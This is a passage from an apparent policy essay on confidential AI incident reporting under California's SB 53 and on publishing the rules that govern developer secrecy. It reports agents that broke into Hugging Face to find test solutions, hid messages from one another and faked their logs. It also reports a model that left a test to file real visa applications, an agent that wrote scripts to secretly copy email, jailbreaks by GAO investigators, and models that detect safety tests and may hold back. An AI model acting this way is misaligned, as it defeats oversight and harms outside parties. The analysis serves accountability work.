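Someone who thinks that confidential reporting can satisfy the publicity condition might argue as follows.

1. The public has authorized certain officials to receive the information.
2. These officials are competent to judge it.
3. They can act on what they learn.
4. They are answerable to the public for what they do with it.
5. When officials like these have the information, the public doesn't need it too.

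People accept this reasoning about medicines. Hardly any patients read the trial data on their pills, because a regulator has read it and can keep a bad drug off the market. Lazar reasoned similarly when he suggested that an army explain its AI-assisted decisions to citizens' representatives in a secure setting.

The fifth premise is too strong. People want to know a rule partly to plan around it and partly to judge whether it is justified. An official can do some of the judging for them, but can't do their planning. Letting somebody at Cal OES read the topic list doesn't help the vaccine researcher choose her next project. Confidential reporting therefore works better for test results, which outsiders mainly want to check, than for rules that restrict what people can do.

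Authorization is the easiest premise to defend in California. Elected legislators passed SB 53 in public and named the office that receives the reports, Cal OES. But the law also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. If Cal OES used this power, Californians would be relying on federal officials whom their Legislature had not chosen.

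Competence is more doubtful. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the Act, remarks that it "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". Experience with emergencies such as evacuations may not equip the office to judge whether a model could escape its developer's control. It could hire experts, but SB 53 gives them summaries to read, and even an expert can't tell whether monitoring was adequate from a summary that merely asserts it was. The UK's AISI was much better placed to assess Claude Mythos Preview because it ran its own tests.

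SB 53 also gives Cal OES little power to act. The office can review a report and pass it on, but the Act doesn't empower it to demand the full assessment behind a summary, inspect a company or order a developer to stop using a model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, but the reporting rules don't make a developer liable for a dangerous practice that it promptly reports.

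The secrecy of the reports weakens the premise about answerability. Voters can't easily blame an official for ignoring a warning if they don't know he received one. The secret interpretation of section 215 is a discouraging precedent. Citizens were still debating library records when a court had already approved that interpretation and the government was acting on it. Legislators can question officials for the public, but they need to know what to ask about.

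### The breach that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators at Hugging Face believe an agent searched the company's platform for reference solutions instead of solving its exercise. They recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruder exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, but the only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

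Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems three days later, on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and announced the incident on 21 July.

On 10 August legislators questioned state officials about the breach at a public hearing. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Snow's answer is easy to understand for the three kinds of incident that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, because nobody was hurt and losing control of a model isn't enough by itself.

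The provision on deception is less clear. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to subvert monitoring. The exclusion for tests doesn't obviously apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not to get the agents to deceive OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES could reasonably decide that it didn't, because stealing the solutions to a test is very different from killing 50 people, though others could reasonably argue that agents able to escape, conceal their activity and break into another company make such a catastrophe more likely.

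A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't justify excluding this one. Snow also gave his answer before METR published its findings in late August. If the office hadn't yet seen evidence of the faked logs, it judged the hardest part of the definition without the most relevant facts.

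Cal OES did answer to the public in this case, and legislators learned as a result that their definition had missed the best-known AI accident of the year. By September, Newsom had asked for ways to widen it. However, legislators could hold the hearing only because they already knew about the breach. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept quiet, nobody would have asked Snow why he hadn't received a report.

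The reporting deadline wouldn't have helped much either. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Counting from 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, nearly two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A deadline that starts on discovery also doesn't require companies to look for breaches. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

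### What the public learned without the channels

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. This is fairly strong evidence that the mandatory systems have gaps. Officials may still have received reports, since a confidential system could work without the public noticing, but Cal OES has confirmed that the most prominent incident was outside its system.

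People learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack from voluntary disclosure, including that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, could report this because OpenAI gave them access, but OpenAI also limited what they could investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew.

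European law required more reporting but had a similar weakness. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI points out that the EU's system doesn't require an independent investigation. Officials who receive a company's account of its own accident learn what the company believes or is willing to admit, but they may still not know why the accident happened.

Anthropic reported one of its own incidents to the US government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Across May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

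This incident was far less harmful than an epidemic, but it showed that a model would leave its test when something went wrong. SB 53 does not require developers to report it. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an under secretary at the Department of War in charge of designing a process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. According to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, at the end of November companies still decided how, when and what to report.

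### Receiving a report and compelling one

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could legally demand information from OpenAI by subpoena, a power that SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES. He served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. When he sued the following month, he stated in his complaint that OpenAI had told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 such incidents.

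The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own count and doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. Many of the unreported incidents may have been trivial. No court has tested the complaint, and OpenAI said in a statement to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Even so, the public had heard about only a third of the incidents OpenAI counted.

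An investigator also has limits. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave him little else, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that the true extent of the problem is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency". But he can ask a court to enforce his demands and order the company to change its practices. He can also publish what he learns in a complaint, as he did with the figure of 80. An office that only receives reports has no comparable way to find out what a company omitted.

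This difference matters to the argument that officials can stand in for the public. Patients trust a medicines regulator because it can demand more data and refuse a licence, not just because it has the trial results. If it could only file the results, patients would have reason to ask to see them. In the pathogen example, a developer's confidential letter about its novice test would do little to reassure the researcher if the recipient couldn't ask how many novices took part.

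Compulsory investigation is a poor substitute for routine reporting. Bonta began investigating only after the Hugging Face attack had become public. A subpoena is useful once officials suspect something, but a good reporting system should give them reasons for suspicion before anyone is harmed. California gives these two powers to different offices. It might do better to let the officials who read the reports demand the evidence behind them.

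### A delay in telling Australia

Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. In a case involving an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI reportedly learned of the problem in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

If those dates are right, the government waited between 10 and 40 days to be told, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. SB 53's 15-day limit, had it applied, would have allowed this delay only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August. A company may need some of that time to check its records, because a false alarm would waste officials' time. But a government whose health portal may be insecure can start protecting it as soon as it hears a rough account.

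The case also shows why it matters which public an official represents. Under SB 53, a report would have gone to Cal OES, which could have passed it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency. The Act doesn't require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system, and its list of recipients does not mention foreign governments. Californian officials may have Californians' authorization and answer to them, but Australians didn't elect these officials and can't dismiss them, so an Australian patient has no basis for accepting that Cal OES knew on her behalf.

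A duty to notify the victim would fix part of this. It would also raise fewer worries about secrecy than a public announcement, because the victim of a break-in usually has the strongest reason to keep an unrepaired flaw quiet. A developer that discovers a flaw in a laboratory's security could tell the laboratory immediately and inform the public after the flaw is repaired.

### What California's advisers proposed

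On 18 November 2026 Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by four outside experts: former White House staff Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, and professors Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield. He had commissioned it in September, when he asked how the state could make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

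The advisers recommended requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. According to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters, they also proposed that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The state would license independent auditors and could order a company to shut down a dangerous system it had refused to contain. Random Lengths News reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set the baseline safety standards.

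These changes would strengthen the premise that officials can act. With a shutdown power, an incident report could lead directly to a decision that protects people. A wider definition would also give Cal OES something to put in its annual report. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the Act's reporting thresholds when it passed. If the definition stays the same, the first annual report could contain no incidents, and readers wouldn't know whether companies had been safe or had merely stayed below the threshold.

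The shorter deadline would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because 48 hours from 19 July would have ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI made its announcement. It would have mattered more in the Medicare case if California had also required OpenAI to notify Australia, because 10 September is more than 48 hours after any date in August.

A wide definition could overwhelm officials, who have limited time. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. An engineer would want to know about this, since the next agent might run its scripts. But if developers had to report every bad line of a model's code, Cal OES would receive thousands of reports and might miss a serious one. A possible compromise is to require an urgent report when a model reaches an outside system or defeats a safeguard,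 and a periodic count of failed attempts. Publishing the count would also help the public and seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Faster and wider reporting wouldn't by itself make officials more accountable. CalMatters's account of the recommendations mentions no change to the public-records exemption. Cal OES could receive eighty reports instead of none and still tell the public very little. As officials gain more power to act on secret information, people have more reason to ask how they use that power, especially if they order a company to switch off a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

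California had not turned the recommendations into law by the beginning of December. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. That would have required a special session, which the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought unlikely. He told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new Legislature would meet briefly on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office.

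On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare to implement the new laws before they passed. He said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting" and a shutdown power. An executive order can get staff and forms ready, but only a new law can change the 15-day deadline and the definition of a critical safety incident, because both are in a statute.

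### Two designs for a better channel

The advisers focused on accidents. Two earlier proposals cover what a developer learns from testing a model's dangerous abilities, which is closer to the dispute over the pathogen filter.

Under Bowen and colleagues' 2025 proposal, developers tell the public whether a model has crossed a specific threshold, and send a government institute the full results from before and after they add safeguards. The institute then publishes a summary. In the pathogen example, the developer would announce that its model gives significant help to novices. The institute would see the number of novices, their scores, the questions and the model's answers. It might then write, "We have read the full results and agree with the verdict, but the test was small." This would give the researcher some information about the quality of the evidence without revealing much to an attacker.

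The institute's summary is essential to this design. Otherwise the public would see only the company's verdict and couldn't tell whether officials agreed, disagreed or hadn't read the file. By publishing a summary, officials commit themselves to a judgement that people can later blame them for. Other experts still can't repeat the analysis, but they can compare the institute's judgements with what happens after a model is released.

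A recent investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggests that such summaries are practical. In spring 2026 GAO secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bomb scenario and two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards on every platform and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours on each. GAO published this result in November but withheld the prompts and methods.

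The published finding is useful even without the methods. Citizens can learn from it that determined people can defeat the safeguards of four widely used products, and legislators can learn that refusals are not enough. But GAO also left individual platforms unnamed in its detailed findings, so a reader can't tell which company did worst. There is some security reason for this, since an attacker would choose the weakest product, and a statistical one, since GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. With more trials, the public would have a stronger claim to the comparison, because customers and lawmakers could use it to pressure the worst performer.

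GAO also ran the tests itself, which avoided one weakness of Bowen and colleagues' design. An institute that reads a developer's results has to trust the developer to choose good tests and send all the results. Being able to repeat a few of the tests without warning would put the institute in a stronger position.

The other proposal is older: O'Brien, Ee and colleagues published *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* in 2024, before any American state had a frontier AI law. A dual-use capability is one that people could use for good or harm. The proposal adapts a practice from software security, where researchers report a flaw to those who can fix it before they tell everyone else. Developers and others who discover a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, which would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare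 for the danger.

Suppose the pathogen developer discovers that its model can explain how to avoid the checks that DNA suppliers make on their orders. A public warning would help attackers, and a confidential report that stayed in a state office wouldn't help anyone fix the checks. A coordinator could warn the suppliers so that they could improve them. SB 53 has no equivalent process for a dangerous ability that hasn't yet caused harm.

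This proposal is meant more to protect people than to provide legitimacy. It gives the information to people who can use it, which includes the vaccine researcher only if her laboratory has to prepare for the threat. Bowen and colleagues' design does more for her because it produces a public judgement. The two would work well together. An institute that had read the full results would know which suppliers to warn, and could publish a fuller account once those suppliers had improved their checks.

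Neither design by itself covers the list of blocked topics, because the list is neither a test result nor a newly discovered ability. But an institute with virologists on its staff could compare the list with the developer's usage policy and report whether the filter blocks much more than the policy forbids. It could also check complaints from researchers who believed that a listed topic had stopped them, without revealing the entries. Cal OES can't currently do that for the vaccine researcher.

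Developers could adopt most of this voluntarily, but their existing commitments are weak. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored poorly overall, and OpenAI's let the company summarize what it disclosed. A company that decides what an institute receives can send its best results and summarize the rest. Officials could then judge only what the company chose to show them, and the public would still be relying on the company.

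## Publishing the rules that govern secrecy

If a developer chooses what officials see, the public relies on that choice, perhaps without having read the rules behind it. The most discussed way of reconciling publicity with secrecy is second-order publicity. Under this approach, a developer or government could keep details secret as long as it published the rules for what may be kept secret, who decides, and how long the secrecy lasts.

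In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Dennis Thompson pointed out that officials can't ask the public to approve a particular secret without giving it away. The public can still approve a kind of secret beforehand, so Thompson held that officials must justify their secrecy in a process that isn't itself secret. He and Amy Gutmann had already offered a criterion in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which Sagar quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Under it, officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens must also be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

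Suppose a town council votes in an open meeting to catch speeding drivers with unmarked police cars. Those who dislike the policy can object before it starts. Drivers know that any car might belong to the police, but not which ones do. At the end of the year, the council publishes where the cars were and how many drivers the police stopped. The policy meets all of Gutmann and Thompson's conditions and still catches speeding drivers.

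The developer in the pathogen example can easily announce that it has a topic list and that it won't publish the entries. Providing the later review will be harder, because an entry may stay dangerous for decades.

### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, develops the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep one. She can respond to a shallow secret by asking about it, complaining or looking for another job, but she can do nothing about a deep one, however clever or vigilant she is.

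An announced topic list is a shallow secret and a concealed filter is a deep one, but many cases fall between the two. Pozen measures depth by how many people know that there is a secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of it, the secret becomes shallower even though the public still suspects nothing, because the lawyers have a different job from the spies and may try to stop the plot. Similarly, showing the topic list to one outside vaccine researcher may do more good than showing it to twenty more of the company's security staff.

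A published rule doesn't always make the secrets under it shallow. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government would keep military tactics secret, and most presumably approved, but they did not expect it to conduct radiation experiments on human subjects. Pozen takes this case from Gutmann and Thompson to show that a public rule about secrecy may give no real notice of what officials do under it. A developer that announces "we do not publish the details of our safeguards" has given the researcher fair notice of which topics it keeps secret, but hardly any notice that it will search her old conversations for signs of bad character.

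Pozen also argues that people can't meaningfully consent to deep secrets. They can agree in advance that officials may hide certain things, and judge the results later, but there may be no rational way to consent to actions they will never understand at all. This seems slightly too strong, because a patient can tell a surgeon to do whatever turns out to be necessary without understanding what that might be. But the patient knows that it will be surgery and can ask about it afterward. Without those two things his consent would be worth very little, so the argument holds for secrets that stay deep permanently.

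### What the rule has to contain

Manes proposes, among other principles for reforming secret law, that nothing about its scope should be secret and that public rules should govern it. For the developer in the pathogen example, such a rule might read as follows.

1. We withhold safety information only if publishing it would materially help someone to cause mass harm. We never withhold it to avoid embarrassment.
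2. Our head of biosecurity decides what to withhold and records the reason in writing on the same day.
3. Three outside readers may see everything we withhold. Any of them may say publicly that we should publish an item.
4. We publish each item after a year unless two of the readers agree that it is still dangerous. They must then look at it again every year.
5. Until we publish an item, we publish a description of it, its length, its date and our reason for withholding it.

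An attacker would learn nothing useful from these sentences, so the developer has no security reason to hide them.

The clause on grounds has to do more than mention necessity. Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity alone does not make a government's secrecy legitimate. A government that claims emergency authority to break the principles that normally limit its power must appeal to other principles that permit this (Blog of the APA, 2026). A man who breaks his neighbour's window to put out a fire may be right to do it, but he still owes her an explanation and gains no right to keep her house keys. Similarly, a developer might show that its secrecy prevents epidemics without showing that it should decide what is secret. The public rule supplies some of the authority to decide this if lawmakers adopt it, but much less if the developer merely announces it.

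The description in the fifth clause is a gist, a short public account of a secret document. Pozen proposes something similar for the American executive, which would tell the public what types of action it had taken, for what reasons and under what authority, but not the specific content. Sweden goes further by listing official documents in a register, including some that officials may refuse to release. A line in the developer's register might read: "Blocked topics in virology, about 200 entries, revised in March, withheld because attackers could use the list to avoid our filter."

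With such a register, the researcher would know what to ask for and whom to argue with. Freedom-of-information laws don't solve this problem, because somebody has to request a document before officials will consider releasing it, and people don't request documents they have never heard of. Lawsuits have the same limitation.

The shortest gist of a test result is a statement of whether the model has crossed the threshold, such as OpenAI's when it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. The developer should make this statement on a fixed schedule whatever the answer is, since people would otherwise treat silence as a yes. A plain "no" doesn't show how close the model came. If the threshold is doubling the number of steps novices complete, a model that raises the number by 95% and one that raises it by 5% both get a "no", although the next version of the first may well cross the threshold.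 The developer could add the answers "nearly" and "cannot rule it out" without helping an attacker much more than a "yes" would.

Delayed release is the oldest of these devices. Jeremy Bentham, whom Sagar quotes, reasoned that publishing a secret stops being harmful at some point but never stops doing good. But he admitted that there seems to be no such point for secrets about defence and foreign relations, and Sagar objects that nobody can predict when a secret will become harmless. Officials must therefore decide case by case when to release secrets, and those with something to hide can always say that release is still dangerous.

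The developer can avoid some of this by tying release to events, such as the repair of a weakness or the retirement of a test, instead of dates. For everything else, the fourth clause makes publication the default, so the developer has to persuade two outsiders each year to let it stay secret.

Even on a fixed schedule, late disclosure also leaves the public unable to influence the decision. Pozen points out that a disclosure makes a secret much less deep if it comes while people can still influence the policy. If the CIA revealed an assassination plot the day after carrying it out, the public could no longer prevent it. Similarly, if a developer waits until a year after releasing a model to explain why it did so, the public can no longer influence the release. Delay is therefore more suitable for the evidence behind a decision than for the decision itself.

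### Outside readers

Some outsiders already read material that the public can't see. Under its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sends its risk reports to external reviewers such as METR. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company), and OpenAI pledged to do the same. From 2028 Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits.

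An embedded evaluator can learn things that a reviewer of finished reports can't. He may see the first draft of a risk assessment and hear who objected to it. But because he sees the people he is judging every day, he is more likely to befriend them than an auditor who visits once a year, though that auditor is more likely to miss something.

The value of all these readers depends on who picks and pays them. An auditor hired by a developer knows that the developer can hire a more agreeable one next year. Unpaid reviewers face some of this pressure too, because the company can withdraw their access. A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and a public body assign the readers, perhaps by lot.

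Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, approached the problem differently. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This would help exclude dishonest auditors but would not stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Under SB 813, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify developers' models, and certified developers would get some protection against lawsuits. If developers could choose among several bodies, the bodies would have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the Attorney General would have to be willing to remove those that did.

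Independent experts who read the unredacted report must also be free to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. Otherwise a developer could truthfully announce that experts had read the whole report, while a contract stopped them from adding that half the redactions were there to save the company embarrassment. The experts could object without revealing anything secret by using a fixed form of words, such as "I have read passage 3, and security does not justify withholding it." An attacker would learn only that passage 3 is probably useless to him.

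Secret legislative committees show what happens when readers lack this freedom. According to Sagar, a member who discovers an abuse can't be allowed to tell the newspapers, as a member of an ordinary committee could, because secrecy would then depend on the least discreet member. The committee therefore has to decide as a group, presumably by majority. A majority from the president's party may protect him, and one from the other party may leak whatever embarrasses him. Members may also learn too little to disagree. When the press revealed that the president had authorized wiretapping without warrants, most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, including Ron Wyden, had not known about it.

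The fixed form of words partly answers this, because a single reader can use it without the others' permission and without revealing the secret, but she still has to see the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials who know that citizens may request their files sometimes discuss awkward matters aloud instead of writing them down. A developer's staff could do the same when they expect an outside reader, so the second clause of the specimen rule requires a written reason on the day of the decision. A reader who finds a redaction with no written reason can report that too.

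### A filter that gives worse answers

Suppose the model stops refusing requests that touch the developer's topic list and instead answers them slightly badly, leaving out a step or recommending a poor method, without telling the user. This has a security advantage, because an attacker can map the list by noting which requests the model refuses but can't easily map it from answers that all look helpful.

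The vaccine researcher is much worse off. After a refusal, she would have asked a colleague or applied for an exemption. Instead, she follows the bad advice, the experiment fails, and she spends two months looking for her own mistake. She never complains about the filter, so the developer never learns that the entry was wrong.

The developer might reply that it has published the policy, since its terms state that "on some topics we may reduce the quality of answers without notice." Formally, this resembles the unmarked police cars, since everyone knows the policy and nobody knows where it applies. But a driver doesn't rely on the unmarked car and finds out about it when it stops him, while the researcher relies on the answer and may never find out that its quality was reduced. She therefore can't review the details afterwards, as Gutmann and Thompson require. The model also misleads her,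 beyond withholding information, by presenting the answer as its best.

The developer could keep most of the advantage by labelling every answer in virology: "We limit some answers in this field. Do not rely on this one without checking it." Like a Glomar response, the label would be the same whether or not there was anything to hide. The researcher wouldn't know whether the filter had affected her answer, but she would know to check the method before ordering materials. If she needed better answers, she could ask for verification.

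This still leaves every honest virologist with some doubt. Sending the request to a weaker model and telling the user, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, burdens only those whose requests touch the list, although it reveals more to an attacker. A developer could reasonably choose either of these, but not the silent version, even with a published policy.

### A threshold that moves before a release

In the next case, the developer keeps nothing secret for long. Its published threshold is reached when novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices without it. In the final test, they complete 2.2 times as many. The developer raises the threshold to 2.5 times, releases the model the next day, and publishes the new framework three weeks later with a justification.

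SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change, so this timetable appears to be lawful. The developer may even have a good reason for the change, such as new evidence that the old exercise was too easy. But the public could not object while an objection could still have made a difference. A reader would also need to know both the score and the dates to tell whether the developer changed the threshold to fit the result.

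The published rules therefore need a clause about changing them. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately, since nobody outside the company needs time to object to more caution. Looser ones could take effect after 60 days and apply only to models the developer has not yet begun to test. If the old threshold was a mistake, the developer could either wait the 60 days or shorten the wait by asking its outside readers to confirm the mistake publicly.

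Medical regulation offers a more flexible model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats AI devices that change after approval. The maker specifies in advance which changes it may make, and any other change requires a new review. An AI developer could likewise state that it may replace a test exercise with another of equal difficulty, but may not raise the multiple without an outside review. This works much less well when the company enforces its own limits, as Rost says of existing AI safety policies.

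### A danger that nobody may name

Sometimes even a gist would be harmful. Suppose the developer discovers that its model can turn some ordinary industrial process into a cheap way of killing many people, and that no one seems to have thought of it. Attackers would learn where to look if the developer announced a new threshold for that industry, listed the industry in its register, or explained to an engineer why the model had refused her.

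The developer can still publish a rule for such cases in advance. It could say that it may find dangers it cannot safely name, that it will tell specified outsiders about any such danger within two days, and that it will publish the category once defences exist. If it printed this in every report, whether or not it had found anything, the public would know that such a secret might exist, but not whether one did.

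This is close to a deep secret, and Pozen finds no democratic justification for deep secrets, only an argument from necessity. He suggests they are less objectionable when those keeping the secret have clear authority to act, there is a crisis, the aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would cause severe harm, and the secret is fully acknowledged as soon as possible afterwards. The industrial process does well on most of these conditions. Its weakest point is the developer's authority, which is a reason for lawmakers to write the exception instead of leaving it to companies.

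The outsiders also need to come from different fields. A weapons expert could judge whether the danger is real, someone from the industry could start work on a defence, and a lawyer could check whether the developer was using the exception to hide something else, such as selling the dangerous capability to an army. People who had accepted a rule about unnamed dangers would not have expected such a sale, just as wartime Americans did not expect the radiation experiments. The exception should therefore allow the developer to withhold the name of a danger, but never what it does with the dangerous capability.

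The refused engineer gets the least from this arrangement. The developer can tell her only that it can't help and can't say why. That may be tolerable if very few people are in her position and the secrecy ends when defences are ready. It would not be tolerable for routine virology, where the developer can name the field and publish a useful gist.

### Objections to second-order publicity

One objection is that the developer has made public only its rules for keeping secrets. The researcher wanted to know which topics the filter blocks, and she has received a document about how the developer decides what to withhold. If the rule about secrets needs to be public, perhaps the rule about that rule does too, and so on forever.

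The regress stops quickly because the specimen rule contains nothing secret, so the developer can publish all of it. The complaint about the topic list is stronger. The researcher can use a public rule to judge whether the developer should have such lists, but not whether her topic belongs on this one. She needs the outside readers for that, and a way to send them her case.

Condon notes that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. If a government admits that it has photographs of prisoners but won't release them, citizens know that the photographs exist but not whether they show a crime. Second-order publicity gives people a starting point for questions, but admitting that a secret exists doesn't show that it is innocent.

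Another objection is that a general rule can permit almost anything. Sagar expects that an executive forced to give reasons for secrecy will give very general ones. When he wrote in 2007, American governments had refused for half a century to publish even the total budget of their intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, warned Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the details would soon come out. But the American government has published a yearly total for its national intelligence programme since 2007 and still keeps most of the details secret. So officials can exaggerate how much a gist would reveal, and a legislature can sometimes make them publish it anyway.

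The developer could also test whether a rule is too general by giving two outside readers the rule and the same 50 internal documents, and asking each to decide separately which ones the developer may withhold. If they agree on 45, the rule is guiding their decisions, but if they agree on only 27, they are doing little better than chance and the developer should rewrite the rule. The readers would also agree under a rule that let the developer withhold everything, so the set should include at least a few documents that are merely embarrassing, which the rule should not allow the developer to withhold.

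The objection that citizens still can't check the facts is harder to answer. Sagar says that asking officials to calculate the harm from disclosure is like asking a suspect to provide the evidence. He thinks bringing in judges or legislators doesn't solve this, because citizens can't see their work either and so have no good reason to trust them. He concludes that, in practice, democracies depend on leaks.

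Some of this applies to the outside readers, but the developer can give citizens indirect evidence. Outsiders have more reason to believe that an entry is justified when readers with opposed interests agree on it than when the readers all come from the same small profession. An association of vaccine researchers could nominate one reader, for example, and a biosecurity institute another. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) makes a similar recommendation for government. It argues that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough and proposes adversarial practices to check unjustified secrecy. The developer can also release entries after a delay. If it publishes 30 old entries and independent virologists find that 28 were justified, that is some evidence about the entries that remain hidden, provided that the developer didn't choose which ones to release.

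A reader can check the list without seeing all of it. If 20 of its 200 entries are unjustified and she examines 20 entries chosen at random, she has about an 89% chance of finding at least one unjustified entry. A developer that fears leaks could therefore show each reader a random tenth of the list and still expect to get caught if it had filled the list carelessly. Citizens would still have to trust the reader, but they would no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

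These replies assume that a competent person who reads the secret material can tell what is true. Rost argues that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. He distinguishes several kinds of opacity, not all of which disclosure can fix. If a company hides a simple sentencing program such as COMPAS as a trade secret, forcing disclosure is enough, because anyone with statistical training can assess the program. It isn't enough when a system detects that somebody is testing it and changes its behaviour. Rost reports that frontier models can recognize safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80%.

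In the pathogen example, the model might recognize the novice exercise as a test and give the novices worse advice than it would give a real attacker. The developer would then honestly but wrongly report that the model had not crossed the threshold, and an outside reader with the unredacted file would make the same mistake.

Rost also identifies a self-referential opacity, in which a company sets its own standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results. He thinks disclosure fails here because nobody outside the company is in a position to use it. This problem seems less fundamental than that of a model behaving differently when tested. Illinois's audits and the pledges of embedded evaluators are meant to enable someone outside the company to use what is disclosed, though Rost is right that publishing more documents would not achieve this.

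His broader claim, that legitimacy suffers as systems outstrip their overseers, rests on thinner evidence. He rated AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, including legitimacy and accountability. Sentencing software was strained or failing on three dimensions, the FDA's regime for medical devices on one, the EU's AI Act on three, the UK's AISI on four and the laboratories' voluntary commitments on all six. But he did all the ratings himself, and the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions. He says his cases can't show whether capability or weak institutions explain the pattern, and he offers it as a hypothesis.

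Models that detect tests are a real problem whatever happens to the ratings, but they affect some secrets more than others. People wrote the topic list, so a virologist who reads it can tell whether an entry is foolish, however capable the model is. Experts can judge the definition of a threshold in the same way. Verdicts about what a model can do and claims about which requests it has learned to refuse are much more vulnerable to this problem, because both depend on how the model behaves when somebody is watching.

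A developer can partly allow for this by stating in the gist how it checked for signs that the model recognized the test, and by applying the threshold's safeguards when it can't rule out that the model held back. The power to intervene also matters more as verdicts become less reliable. Rost observes that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works.
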